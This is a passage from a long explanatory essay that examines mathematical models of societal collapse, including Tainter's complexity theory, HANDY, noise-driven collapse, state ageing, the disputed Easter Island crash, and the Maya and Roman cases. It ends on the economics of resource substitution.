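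Tainter replies that such deliberate simplification is very rare. The case also raises a problem for his definition of collapse. He says that cities across Anatolia shrank to fortified hilltops and that there was little education beyond basic reading and arithmetic. That looks like a large loss of complexity, which would be a collapse under his definition if it was rapid enough. He classifies it as resilience because the state survived and recovered.

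The theory also adds up costs and benefits across society as a whole. Tainter acknowledges that the benefits often go to people at the top while those at the bottom bear the costs, and that rulers may not see those costs. Suppose the rulers of the kingdom in the earlier example receive half the benefits and bear a tenth of the costs. They then do best with five layers, which give them a net gain of 43 units. Everyone else together loses 5 units and would be better off with no administration, although the kingdom as a whole is still 38 units ahead. Most people could therefore welcome a collapse long before total costs exceeded total benefits.

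Luke Kemp, who wrote *Goliath's Curse*, a history of societal collapse, considers inequality the main cause of collapse. In a 2025 interview on the podcast *The Great Simplification*, he says settlements tend to start out egalitarian, become more unequal and hierarchical, and often become unstable once inequality is high. *The People's History of Collapse* adds that historians usually see collapse through records of emperors and nobles, who had the most to lose.

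Both accounts predict a growing hierarchy before a collapse, so evidence of one does not favour either account. They differ on what would prevent the collapse. If Kemp is right, sharing power and wealth more equally should make a society more stable even if its institutions cost as much as before. In Tainter's theory, more equal sharing would help only if it also made people more willing to cut costs, for instance because those who decided on new institutions then had to pay for them.

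## Can random shocks bring down a growing civilisation?

In Tainter's theory, the event that finally brings down a society is a matter of chance. A society that has used up its spare problem-solving capacity may last for generations if no invasion or drought comes along. Modellers represent such events as random noise and run the same model many times to see how often the simulated society collapses.

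Noise matters most near a threshold, such as the 2,000 trees below which the shade-dependent forest dies out. Suppose regrowth and steady felling hold that forest at 2,100 trees, and luck with storms and seedlings typically adds or removes 50 trees a year. A single year rarely removes 100 trees, but bad years can add up. If a share $\varphi$ of any disturbance is still there a year later, the forest's distance $x$ from its usual size follows

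$$x_{t+1} = \varphi x_t + \text{shock}, \qquad \text{typical size of } x = \frac{50}{\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}}.$$

If 90% of each disturbance remains after a year instead of half, the typical swing grows from 58 trees to 115, even though the storms are no worse. A swing of 115 is more than the safety margin, so the forest will probably cross the threshold before long.

### Slow recovery as a warning

Heavier felling weakens the regrowth that returns the forest to its usual size, so $\varphi$ rises towards one. The swings get larger, and each year looks more like the year before, because $\varphi$ is also the correlation between one year's distance from the usual size and the next year's. Researchers call this critical slowing down. It is appealing in practice because they can look for it in past fluctuations without knowing where the threshold is.

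Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, looked for loss of resilience in the American Southwest. Tree rings in old building timber show how many trees people felled each year between about AD 500 and 1300. The region went through five transformations in that time, in which building slumped and people changed their settlements, pottery and rituals. The correlation between the number of trees felled in one year and the next rose before four of the five. Scheffer and colleagues compared this pattern with 1,000 randomised series and put the probability of it arising by chance at 0.4%. The fluctuations also grew larger.

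Drought alone doesn't explain the timing, since several periods that were as bad or worse for maize passed without a transformation. But tree felling is only an indirect sign of how people felt about their society, and some of the transformations may have involved little loss of population.

The warning also appears only if the system approaches the threshold gradually. Clarke and colleagues (2026) note that such indicators become less reliable when outside conditions change rapidly. A storm that fells half of a healthy forest gives no such warning.

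### Garrett's 10,000 runs

Garrett adds noise to the growth rate of wealth, $\eta$, because his equation never takes a civilisation from growth to decline without an external shock. His simulated civilisations start with wealth growing at 0.5% a year. Technological change, $\eta_{\text{tech}}$, is 3% a year in one set of runs and −1% in the other. Without noise, wealth would be growing at 1.36% a year after a century in the first set and 0.11% in the second. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points a year, and Garrett runs the simulation 10,000 times.

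A switch into decline is most likely when growth is close to zero, but the steepest collapses occur in the model runs with innovation. Garrett concludes that a fast-innovating economy might also be seen as a "bubble economy" without long-term resilience. He suggests that a common global culture speeds up growth but also lets everything decline together, and compares this to Ireland's dependence on the potato before the famine.

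Both results follow from his growth equation. The table gives the yearly change in the growth rate, in percentage points, before any noise.

| Growth rate of wealth | Change with $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ = 3% | Change with $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ = −1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +0.010 | −0.010 |
| 0.1% | +0.003 | −0.001 |
| −0.1% | −0.003 | +0.001 |
| −0.5% | −0.020 | 0 |
| −1% | −0.050 | −0.010 |

All these changes are smaller than a typical shock of 0.1 points, so luck affects growth more than they do in the early decades. If each shock carries over into later years, 25 years of shocks typically add up to 0.5 points, as much as the starting growth rate. Solving the equation on that assumption shows that about one in five innovating civilisations falls into runaway decline before its growth reaches the 1.5% ceiling. In the declining case, growth first reaches zero after about 45 years on average.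 Innovation therefore makes collapse less likely but steeper if it happens, and calling the innovating economy a bubble describes only the steeper collapse.

The equation also contains a form of critical slowing down. When the growth rate is near its ceiling, the effect of a small shock on it halves in about 23 years if $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ is 3%, but in 69 years if it is 1%. Slower technological change would bring growth closer to zero and make each setback last longer. Such slow recoveries would be very hard to detect in the half-century of good energy data.

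### How much depends on the kind of noise?

Garrett's results depend on two choices about the noise, one of which is that each shock affects growth for more than a year. If shocks lasted only a year, a growth rate of 0.5% would be five standard deviations above zero, and the chance of negative growth in a given year would be about 1 in 3.5 million.

The other assumption is that shocks are added to the growth rate, however large or small that rate is. If shocks were instead proportional to the growth rate, a bad year might cut growth by a fifth, from 0.5% to 0.4%, and a second would cut it to 0.32%. No series of such cuts can make a positive rate negative, so no growing civilisation would ever go into decline, and the model would produce neither mild nor steep collapses.

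Garrett's choice of additive noise is reasonable for wars and oil shortages, because both subtract from the growth rate. Suppose new material adds 2% a year and losses take away 1.5%. A war that raises losses by a third brings growth to zero, and so does a shortage that cuts intake by a quarter. Garrett's growth formula seems to favour proportional noise for some shocks, because energy reserves and the energy cost of materials multiply the growth rate. With the decay parameter held fixed, an oil shortage would shrink growth without reversing it. But the parameter rises in a shortage, because buildings rust at the same rate while intake falls.

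The assumption that shocks last is harder to defend. When a war ends, losses usually fall and rebuilding begins. Some shocks do last, such as the permanent loss of an energy source, but treating every shock this way exaggerates the danger. The steepness of the innovators' collapse is also questionable, because it assumes that technological change means the same thing when growth is negative, which Garrett's derivation doesn't support.

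### HANDY with good and bad years

Patry and colleagues added noise to the population in the version of HANDY without elites. Each year the population grows or shrinks by a random amount proportional to its size, on top of its normal births and deaths. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 years for each setting and counted a run as collapsed when population, nature or wealth reached zero.

The two main noise levels have standard deviations of 3% and 10% of the population. About twice a century, a shock removes more than 6% of the people at the lower level and more than 20% at the higher level.

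| Depletion rate (optimal = 1) | Without noise | Runs collapsed with 3% noise | Runs collapsed with 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settles smoothly | None | Under 10% |
| 2.5 | Swings, then settles | None | About 10% |
| 4 | Repeated cycles | Under 1% | Over 40% after 1,000 years |
| 5.5 | Collapses | 75% by about year 550, 90% after 1,000 years | Over 60% after 1,000 years |

In the bottom row, noise delays collapse in some societies. Every run would collapse without noise, but with 3% noise, one in ten is still going after 1,000 years. Several bad years in a row can reduce the population while some nature is left, which gives nature time to recover. By the end of the 1,500 years, more than 80% of these societies have collapsed at every noise level.

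The paper's abstract describes HANDY's results as robust to shocks of up to about 10% of the population, though its conclusion puts the limit at about 3%. Both figures appear in the results, but for different depletion rates. A society that depletes nature faster can withstand only smaller shocks. At the optimal rate, fewer than 10% of runs collapse until the noise reaches about 18%. At 2.5 times that rate, the threshold is about 10%. At four times the optimal rate, the noise must stay below about 3% for almost no runs to collapse.

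Strong noise slows growth partly because a percentage gain doesn't make up for an equal percentage loss. A gain of 25% followed by a loss of 25% leaves a population at 94% of its original size. If the shocks act in yearly steps, noise of 20% lowers long-run growth by about two percentage points a year, which cancels all the growth a well-fed population in HANDY can achieve. Noise that strong would destroy a society however carefully it used its land. Patry and colleagues say such large disturbances are extremely rare in the real world.

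They also report that noise damps the cycles of growth and collapse, and that at 10% noise the cycles disappear. But their curves show the average of 1,000 runs. If random shocks make one society peak while another is at its low point, the average will look flat even when every society is still cycling. The graphs alone therefore cannot show how much noise damps the cycles in any single society.

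Collapse in the bottom row also depends on cut-offs in the computer code. The program sets the population to zero when two people or fewer remain, and sets nature to zero if a calculation step would make it negative. HANDY's exact equations never take nature to zero, so the percentages for the heaviest depletion partly reflect these rules. The cut-offs may also explain why so many runs end around year 550, just after the first low point, because societies are closer to the cut-offs then. The noise in the model is always proportional to the population, so shocks are not relatively larger at that point, contrary to what Patry and colleagues suggest.

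### Several stresses at once

A random shock may arrive while other conditions are getting worse. Willcock, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested this combination in *Earlier collapse of Anthropocene ecosystems driven by multiple faster and noisier drivers*, using models of an Indian lagoon fishery, Easter Island, a forest dying back as it warms, and a lake polluted with phosphorus. In each model, one main stress grows steadily. In the Easter Island model, for example, it is the number of trees each islander clears. They added random variation to the main stress, introduced up to two other stresses, and ran each model at least 70,000 times.

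Collapse came 38–81% sooner with strong extra stresses and strong noise together than under the main stress alone. Collapse here means an abrupt change in the fish stock, human population, tree cover or phosphorus level. In the fishery, where the simulated future began in 2015, the typical collapse moved from 2047 to 2035, or from 32 years after the start to 20. On Easter Island, it moved from year 1179 of the simulation to year 225.

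Noise had a larger effect than the extra stresses in the fishery model, but a much smaller one in the other three. The overall results were the same whether the noise grew with the main stress or stayed constant, whereas Garrett's result depends on that choice.

Most of these collapses would have happened anyway. When Willcock and colleagues combined noise with extra stresses, only 2–9% of collapses occurred at levels of the main stress too low to cause one by itself. This share is small partly because the main stress never stops growing in the models, so it is likely to break the system eventually. Willcock and colleagues describe their figures as possible worst cases. The fishery model, the most complex of the four, showed the smallest change.

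### Crises that start inside the society

Jochim and Bornholdt (2025), in *Self-organized Collapse of Societies*, describe a society that makes itself so vulnerable that a tiny shock can bring it down. Everyone starts with one unit of wealth. In each round, a person's investment either multiplies their wealth by a fixed factor or fails and returns it to one. A few lucky people become extremely rich, which raises the average until almost everyone is below it.

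Occasionally, a randomly chosen person compares their wealth with the average. If they have less, they wipe out someone else's fortune and provoke another random person to make the same comparison. The chain ends when it reaches someone with at least average wealth. If a fraction $p$ of people are below average, then

$$\text{chance of at least } d \text{ losses} = p^d, \qquad \text{average number of losses} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

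A chain destroys an average of 1.7 fortunes when 63% of people have below-average wealth, and 99 when 99% do. The true figures differ slightly because average wealth falls as fortunes disappear. The chance that a chain starts never changes, so the extra damage comes entirely from the distribution of wealth. After a large crash the distribution is narrower, later chains stay short, and the cycle begins again. With other settings, wealth stays fairly steady because investment losses or frequent small chains stop large fortunes from building up.

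Jochim and Bornholdt find that the cycle takes a few centuries, similar to the timescale of major political crises in historical data. Their estimate is roughly the time the luckiest person needs to reach the top, and at 3% annual growth a fortune takes about 470 years to grow a millionfold. The match gives the model only limited support, because many other processes that compound at a few per cent a year would also take centuries. The collapse in this model is a loss of wealth, and the model does not include deaths, government or the defence of property.

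### Disasters, depletion and recovery

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) combines random disasters and resource depletion in one model. A civilisation uses up its resources at a constant rate and collapses when they run out. It can also collapse because of a disaster, which has the same probability every year. After either kind of collapse, it lies dormant for some decades, then restarts with a fraction of its original resources. Blanco and colleagues simulated each of ten imagined futures 200 times over 1,000 years.

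The civilisations were active for between 38% and 100% of the millennium. The lowest figure comes from Living with the Land, a future without disasters. Its civilisation uses 2.5 units of resources a year, so its first 600 units last 240 years. It then lies dormant for 100 years, restarts with only 60 units and exhausts them in 24 years. This cycle of dormancy and restart repeats until the end of the millennium.

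In the Sword of Damocles future, resources would last 1,600 years, but there is a 0.5% chance of disaster each year, so the chance of avoiding one for 1,000 years is below 1%. The Transhumanism future has enough resources for 25,000 years and a yearly disaster risk of 0.05%, but about a third of its runs still collapse. In both futures, random disasters alone can bring down a civilisation with plenty of resources left.

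Blanco and colleagues varied each factor separately and found that the rate of depletion and the fraction of resources recovered usually mattered most. Disaster risk mattered most only in the Sword of Damocles scenario. They conclude that a civilisation's fate is "less a matter of luck than of design". But they chose the parameter values to fit their stories about the future rather than measuring them. Their test varied the depletion rate 25-fold and capped disaster risk at 0.5% a year, so different ranges could produce a different ranking. They also assumed no depletion and no disasters in the two futures that never collapse.

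### Do states become more fragile with age?

In the technosphere model, disaster risk doesn't depend on a civilisation's age. If real states ended only through bad luck of this kind, a state that had lasted 200 years would be as likely to end next year as one that had lasted 20. Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of 42 empires found this kind of constant risk.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, reached a different result with 324 premodern states. They used survival analysis, which is also used to study human deaths and machine failures. The risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then stayed level. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports the same pattern in a second database of 291 political units. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles about every six or seven years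 and keeps rising, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

This is evidence that states change internally as they age. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality, and institutions that extract wealth from the population as possible causes. Their survival data do not show which of these is responsible, so the result is as compatible with Tainter's theory as with HANDY.

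Not all 324 states collapsed. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, explains that a state's end in this database may be a full collapse, a change of political system or just a new ruling elite, as when one Chinese dynasty replaced another. The dates are rough and follow common expert opinion. The database also leaves out several societies prominent in books about collapse, including the Maya, Minoan Crete and Easter Island, because their dates or status as states are too uncertain.

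Gaps in the record could produce some of the pattern too. Historians are less likely to know of a state that lasted only ten years, and leaving out short-lived states would make young ones look safer than they were. The levelling off after two centuries might mean that states stop becoming more fragile, or that the fragile ones have already gone, leaving a sturdier group.

### When is a shock the cause?

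One way to test whether random shocks cause a collapse is to rerun the model without them. Without this noise, HANDY societies at 5.5 times the optimal depletion rate still collapse, so the noise mostly affects when they do. At the optimal rate, a society survives indefinitely without noise, but very strong noise destroys it. The same is true of the Transhumanism future.

In many cases, the shock and a thin safety margin will both cause the collapse, and removing either would prevent it. The forest of 2,100 trees would survive without storms, but the same storms would do no lasting harm to a forest of 5,000. Such cases may occur in HANDY at the parameter values that allow two long-run outcomes, but Patry and colleagues did not choose the four depletion rates they tested to find them.

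Researchers cannot rerun history, so they often compare repeated shocks. Patry and colleagues point out that earthquakes destroyed Minoan palaces many times and the Minoans rebuilt them more grandly. They take this as a reason to look for deeper causes when a society falls. Tim Kohler, who worked on both the Pueblo and the ageing studies, likewise says of droughts and catastrophes that "often they are just triggers".

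However, a society that survives earlier shocks and falls to a later one has not necessarily decayed from within. A slowly recovering forest can survive nine storms and die in the tenth just because the ninth came a year before. But such bad timing would not by itself make the risk of collapse climb for two centuries, as it does in the survival data.

In one case in the Pueblo record, the shock itself may have mattered more. In the late thirteenth century, building stopped during a severe climatic downturn, and all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region for the south and southeast. Scheffer and colleagues found no clear sign of slowing recovery before this final transformation, but the period was short and the data noisy, so slowing could have gone undetected.

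## Do the collapses of the past fit the models?

Nobody doubts that Pueblo farmers left the Four Corners region, but the collapse on Easter Island, the case modellers have used most, may never have happened.

### The crash that modellers tried to explain

Modellers took their history of Easter Island from archaeologists. *Coupled societies are more robust against collapse* (Roman, Bullock and Brede, 2016) uses a version in which the islanders depleted their resources while their population grew to about 10,000 around 1600 as its benchmark. In that account, the population then crashed, well before Dutch ships arrived in 1722.

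In Brander and Taylor's model, the peak comes around 1300 and the fall is much gentler. According to Roman and colleagues, a later model got the peak right, but in it almost the whole population died at once after 1700. Their own model matched the height and date of the peak as well as the steep fall.

Modellers disagreed on the population history they had to match. Bologna and Flores (2010), in *Mathematical Model of Easter Island Society Collapse*, also took 10,000 as the maximum population, but dated it to about 1300. Another model, which added rats and epidemics, gave plausible curves under every explanation its builders tried, so it could not rule any of them out.

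### What genes, dates and gardens show

*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) tested the story with DNA from the remains of 15 islanders, which collectors had taken to France in the 1870s and 1930s. All 15 were probably born before the 1860s. In that decade, Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the population, and smallpox then reduced it to about 110.

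If most islanders had died in the 1600s, later generations would have descended from a few survivors and shared more DNA. The team used patterns of shared DNA to estimate how the population had changed over 100 generations. They found that it was lowest about 800 years before the people they studied were born, and that it grew steadily from then on. They link the low point to the first settlement of the island.

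Early European visitors estimated the number of islanders at 1,500 to 3,000. If the peak had been 15,000, as some accounts claim, only 10–20% would have survived the crash. The team simulated crashes of different sizes in the 1600s and rejected those that left half the population or less. The simulation that best matched the genomes had no crash. The method measures relative changes in population rather than head counts, and a smaller loss remains possible. But the genomes are strong evidence against the catastrophe in the traditional account.

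Radiocarbon dates are harder to interpret. Researchers use the number of dated remains from each period as a rough guide to population size. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (2020) reports generations-long declines before European contact and links them to climate and the loss of palms. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) attributes the dips in its own curve to sampling error and to the conversion of radiocarbon measurements into calendar dates. None of its fitted models produces a collapse before contact. However, it has too few dates to tell its four hypotheses apart, so it is weaker evidence than the genomes.

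Researchers have also estimated how many people the island could feed. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, used satellite images to map rock gardens, where islanders added stones to keep the soil moist and fertile. They found 0.76 square kilometres of them, compared with earlier estimates of 4.9 to 21.1. They calculated that sweet potatoes from these gardens could feed at most 3,901 people. Their average estimate rose to about 3,000 when they included seafood and other crops.

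That calculation appears to contain a tenfold error. It uses 760 hectares of garden, but 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares. With the smaller area, the same yields would feed at most 390 people, and the average estimate would drop to about 300, far fewer than the early visitors saw. The study therefore can't confirm a population of 3,000, though it weakens the case for 16,000, which relied on much larger gardens.

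The islanders lost their forest to felling and probably also to rats the settlers had brought, but the evidence does not show that most of the islanders died as a result. The well-documented catastrophe came from outside in the 1860s. Recent estimates date the first settlement to 1150–1280 rather than 400, so Brander and Taylor's simulated population peaks at about the time the first real settlers were arriving.

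### One set of equations, two histories

Roman and colleagues add a third stock to the island model, consisting of goods such as stored food, tools and shelter. With $x$ people, a renewable resource $y$ and goods $z$, their equations for Easter Island are

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot x &= (b - d\,e^{-z/(\rho x)})\,x\\
\dot y &= ry(1-y/K) - \alpha xy\\
\dot z &= \alpha xy - sx\,(1-e^{-z/(\rho x)})
\end{aligned}$$

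A well-supplied population grows by 0.2% a year, and one with no goods shrinks by 1%. The harvest rate $\alpha$ is the share of the resource that one person can take in a year, $s$ is what a person needs, and $\rho$ sets how many goods per person count as plenty. As in HANDY, people can live off the store for a while after nature has declined.

The long-run outcome depends on how the harvest rate compares with the lowest rate that can support anyone:

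| Harvest rate (lowest workable rate = 1) | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Nobody can live there |
| 1 to 2.8 | The population settles |
| 2.8 to about 10 | Repeated booms and crashes |
| Above about 10 | People die out and the resource recovers |

Disturbances die away when the harvest ratio is below 2.8, but above that they grow until the society repeats the same boom and crash indefinitely. This change is called a Hopf bifurcation. At equilibrium, the resource stands at its maximum divided by the harvest ratio, so about 36% of it remains at the threshold. Roman and colleagues put Easter Island at 3.6, in the boom-and-crash range.

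That figure depends on the assumed harvest rate. Roman and colleagues drop Brander and Taylor's assumption that only 40% of labour goes into harvesting, which makes each person's harvest rate 2.5 times as high. They call the higher rate debatable and note that it lets the model match the archaeological record. With Brander and Taylor's rate, the ratio is 1.44 instead of 3.6, well below the threshold. With only that change, the modelled population rises gently to a little under 4,000 by 1722 and eventually settles at about 3,050. The same model can therefore produce the crash that archaeologists once described or something close to the steady growth that geneticists now find.

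Changing the number of settlers also shifts the date of the peak. The simulation starts with 1,100 people in the year 400. At 0.2% growth a year, a population takes about 350 years to double, so starting with half as many people would delay the peak by about that long. With Brander and Taylor's 40 settlers, the peak would come after the year 3200.

Badoual and colleagues accept that recent work has disproved the crash, but they still see merit in Brander and Taylor's model because it can describe both a collapse and a steady state with very few parameters. This makes the model useful for exploring what might happen to an island. But because it can fit either history, a good fit is poor evidence that the history is true.

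### Would a neighbour have helped?

Roman and colleagues also imagine a twin island where people harvest at half the rate they assume for Easter Island, or 1.8 times the lowest workable rate. Each year, a tenth of the difference in population moves to the emptier island. Without migration, Easter Island's population crashes repeatedly in the model. With migration, both populations settle because people leave the more crowded island.

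The protection fails if both societies harvest well above the threshold, and they collapse together. When only one does, its average population is higher than it would be alone, but its more careful neighbour's is lower. In another version, people move towards the richer island and some natural resources flow between the two. Both islands reach a steady state, but one ends up empty.

Easter Island lies more than 1,900 kilometres from the nearest inhabited island, so this was never a realistic escape. Roman and colleagues conclude more broadly that a network of societies could withstand collapse better if some of its members harvest lightly. An earlier model of the prehistoric American Southwest found that migration made little difference to where populations settled, so the result may depend on how a modeller represents the links between societies.

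### The Maya: new farming or drought?

Roman (2018), in *Dynamic and game theoretic modelling of societal growth, structure and collapse*, applied a similar approach to the lowland Maya. The model has two kinds of farmer. Swidden farmers clear a plot and then leave it fallow for years, while intensive farmers harvest every year. It also tracks monument builders, monuments and the land's capacity to produce food.

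Roman fitted the model to reconstructed population growth and to the rate at which the Maya built monuments. In the best fit, nobody new takes up intensive farming until 550, and from then on 73% of each new generation do. Food production and population surge, farmers wear out the land faster than it recovers, and the population drops steeply around 900. The results differ from the population record by about 10% and from the monument record by about 15%. Halving the model's rainfall from 800 onward makes little difference, so Roman suggests that drought played a smaller part than many researchers think.

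The population match is less independent than it looks, because the population curve used for comparison was calculated from the growth-rate data. The model has 19 parameters, some taken from research on farming and others tuned to fit the record. The change in 550 also comes from outside the equations. Roman can only speculate about why farmers would have taken up more exhausting work, and mentions war, trade and religion as possible reasons.

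The finding about drought depends partly on how the model treats hunger. Births fall in proportion to food per person, but halving the food supply raises the death rate by only about 6%, so the model is a poor test of whether a drought could have killed many people. Roman reports that in another team's model, a modest drop in rainfall could have reduced the Maya population by 80%, and that class conflict gave the best fit in an earlier set of models.

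Bologna and Flores tried to carry a number from Easter Island to the Maya city of Copán. They assumed that the forest on Easter Island took 100 to 300 years to disappear and that about 3,000 people lived there at the end. This gives the share of the forest that each person cleared in a year:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\text{years}\times\text{people}} \approx 1.1\text{ to }3.3\text{ per million}.$$

Copán declined from about 20,000 people to 5,000. At the clearing rate used for Easter Island, 5,000 people would exhaust their resources in 60 to 180 years, and Bologna and Flores put the actual collapse at about 100 years. The calculation amounts to multiplying Easter Island's range by 3,000/5,000, and the resulting range is wide enough to fit many different collapses. The calculation also treats the time needed to clear a forest as the time a population takes to collapse, but Easter Island apparently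 lost its forest without losing most of its people.

### Rome as a wave

Roman and Palmer (2019), in *The Growth and Decline of the Western Roman Empire*, modelled the thousand years from 500 BC to AD 500 using the size of the army, the area of the empire, and the quantity and silver content of its coins. If $x$ is the army, $y$ the territory and $q$ the silver content, the core of the model before the empire split is

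$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \omega A\left(\frac{q}{C}-1\right), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = \omega C\left(1-\frac{y}{B}\right),$$

with $A$ at 200,000 soldiers, $B$ at 2.5 million square kilometres and $C$ at 50% silver. The constant $\omega$ sets the length of the cycle, and territory follows the army about four years behind. The army grows while coins are more than half silver. Once the empire exceeds 2.5 million square kilometres, further conquests no longer pay, the coins lose silver, and eventually the army and territory shrink. This agrees with Tainter's reading of Rome.

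The model fits the data closely, largely because Roman and Palmer saw that the data resembled sine and cosine curves and worked back to equations that produce such curves. One full wave lasts 1,100 years, longer than the record, so the data can't show whether the wave repeats. They had to add the political split of 395 by hand, as a sudden 55% cut in army and territory. The model also predicts 1.9 million silver-bearing coins in 500 BC, about two centuries before Rome minted silver. Roman and Palmer acknowledge that any number of models could fit the data.

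They suggest that the empire might have lasted centuries longer if Marcus Aurelius had roughly halved its army and territory in 171 and kept the coins at 50% silver. In the equations, this works because the variables stop changing once they are all at equilibrium. But the equilibrium is neutral, so disturbances neither grow nor die away. In the model, a single lost war would set the empire oscillating again indefinitely.

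Historians also dispute the causes. According to an article on History News Network, farming in most of the empire peaked in the fourth century, just before the western collapse. In the article's account, Rome debased its silver coins to pay an army that grew rapidly after the rise of a stronger Persia from the 230s. In Roman and Palmer's equations, the army was already shrinking by then because the coins had fallen below half silver.

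### What would a fair test look like?

A single rise and fall has few features to match: when it starts, how high it goes, when it peaks and how fast it drops. A model with a dozen adjustable numbers can reproduce these for several different reasons. Roman answers that his model still fits the Maya case after moderate changes to its parameters. This makes it less likely that the fit depends on a lucky combination of values but, as with World3, it doesn't test the equations themselves.

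Modellers also chose these societies because they were thought to have collapsed. Roman sees the Hopf bifurcation in both the Easter Island and Maya models as a sign of a general mechanism of collapse. If the Easter Island crash didn't happen, only the Maya case supports that idea.

A fairer test would estimate the parameters from evidence other than the population record, such as crop yields and the regrowth of local trees, and would include societies that survived similar conditions. Suppose researchers estimated harvest rates for 20 Pacific islands. The model of Roman and colleagues predicts crashes on islands with harvest rates above its threshold and steady populations on the rest. If crashes were equally common in both groups, the threshold would not help predict them. The prediction would already have failed for Easter Island, unless the island's real harvest rate was much lower than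 the model assumes.

The Eastern Roman Empire shared the West's coinage and government before the split but lasted until 1453. Roman and Palmer leave it out of their model. If the same equations are applied to the East, starting with the remaining 55% of the army and territory in 395, it shrinks to almost nothing by the early 600s. The model's omission of gold coins might explain the error, but the West used gold too.

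*The Roman Dominate from the Perspective of Demographic-Structural Theory* (Baker, 2011) compares the eastern and western halves of the Roman Empire. The East went through a nearly standard cycle of growth and decline, while the West began to decline around 350, long before the Germanic invasions of the fifth century. Baker suggests that the West had too many elites competing with one another. Debased silver coinage cannot explain the different outcomes by itself, because both halves inherited it.

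## Can technology and substitution remove the limits?

Many economists, including Nordhaus, object that models of resource limits leave out prices. They argue that scarcity in a market raises a resource's price, which rewards anyone who uses less of it or finds or invents a substitute.

### How prices give warning

Suppose oil sells for $60 a barrel, costs $20 to extract, and the interest rate is 5%. An owner who sells now earns $40, which grows to $42 in a year. Leaving the barrel in the ground pays equally well only if next year's price is $62. If owners expect less, they sell now, which lowers today's price and leaves less oil for later, until both choices pay the same. The profit per barrel therefore rises at the interest rate, a rule Harold Hotelling set out in 1931. After 14 years, this profit has nearly doubled and the price is about $99, although plenty of oil may remain.

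Joseph Stiglitz restates the economists' case in Smith's *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (1979), a collection of papers from both sides. He argues that a resource problem is serious only if several conditions all hold: supplies are small relative to use, people can't renew or recycle the resource, production requires it, no substitute is available now or later, and there is little room left to use it more efficiently.

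Past data favour the optimists. If scarce resources were hard to replace, their share of national income should have risen. Stiglitz finds no dramatic shift over the previous century. Land's share has even fallen, from as much as half, although there are far more people per hectare.

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who built his work on thermodynamics, replies in the same volume that this record covers a single mineral bonanza. He compares relying on it to watching one man until he is thirty and concluding that he will never develop hardened arteries. He also doubts that prices protect later generations, who cannot bid for today's oil. Stiglitz answers that each owner expects to sell to a later one, so future demand affects the price now. Georgescu-Roegen thinks this works for about thirty years at most, because few owners look further ahead. Discounting also limits the influence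 of the distant future, since at 3% a year a loss a century away counts for about 5% of the same loss today.

### Constant consumption from a shrinking resource

Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, names three forces that can offset resource limits: technical change, the substitution of capital for resources, and returns to scale. His paper appeared alongside work by Robert Solow and by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, partly in response to *The Limits to Growth*. Their shared model makes output $Y$ from capital $K$, labour $L$ and a flow $R$ from a finite stock $S$. In the case they studied most,

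$$Y = K^{\alpha}L^{\beta}R^{\gamma}, \qquad \int_0^\infty R\,dt \le S,$$

where the exponents add up to one. In competitive markets they equal each input's share of income, for example 0.30 for capital, 0.65 for labour and 0.05 for the resource.

Solow proved that, with a constant population, no technical progress and capital that never wears out, consumption can stay constant forever if and only if $\alpha$ exceeds $\gamma$ (Groth, 2007, *A New-Growth Perspective on Non-Renewable Resources*). Investing exactly the income from the resource, a policy now called Hartwick's rule, gives the highest constant level of consumption.

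To see why, hold output constant and invest the resource's 5% share every year. Capital then grows in a straight line, and the resource flow needed is proportional to $K^{-\alpha/\gamma}$, here $K^{-6}$. Each doubling of capital cuts resource use to one sixty-fourth. Use never stops, but it shrinks so quickly that the total is finite:

$$\text{stock needed} = \frac{K_0/Y}{\alpha-\gamma}\ \text{years of use at the starting rate}.$$

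If capital starts at three years' output and the resource share is 0.05, a resource stock equal to 12 years of current use is enough for ever. With a share of 0.25, the stock must equal 60 years of current use, and with 0.30 no finite stock is enough.

Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) show that decay undermines this result. In *Constant per capita consumption paths with exhaustible resources and decaying produced capital*, capital loses a constant percentage each year. Without technical progress, consumption per person can stay constant only if the population eventually shrinks at the same rate. They call this collapse, and show that enough technical progress prevents it.

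Their model requires extraction to follow Hotelling's rule. Without that requirement, losing "for ever" may matter less than it seems. Suppose people save 30% of output and capital loses 5% of its value a year. Wear then limits capital to six years' output, twice its starting level, so resource use cannot fall below one sixty-fourth of its original rate. Even so, a stock that would last 100 years at the original rate would last about 6,000 years. This figure and Solow's result both depend on capital replacing resources as easily as the formula allows.

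### When is substitution easy enough?

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If the resource becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital, $\sigma$ is the percentage by which firms raise the amount of capital they use per unit of resource. Solow's case has $\sigma = 1$. The general formula is

$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\psi}+\beta L^{\psi}+\gamma R^{\psi}\right)^{1/\psi}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\psi}.$$

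The table uses this formula with a resource weight $\gamma$ of 0.05, and keeps capital and labour fixed in the first three results.

| Elasticity ($\sigma$) | Output if resource use halves | Output if it falls by 90% | Output with no resource | Highest possible output per unit of resource (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 93% | 90% | No limit |
| 1 | 97% | 89% | 0 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 95% | 69% | 0 | 20 |
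| 0.25 | 90% | 27% | 0 | 2.7 |

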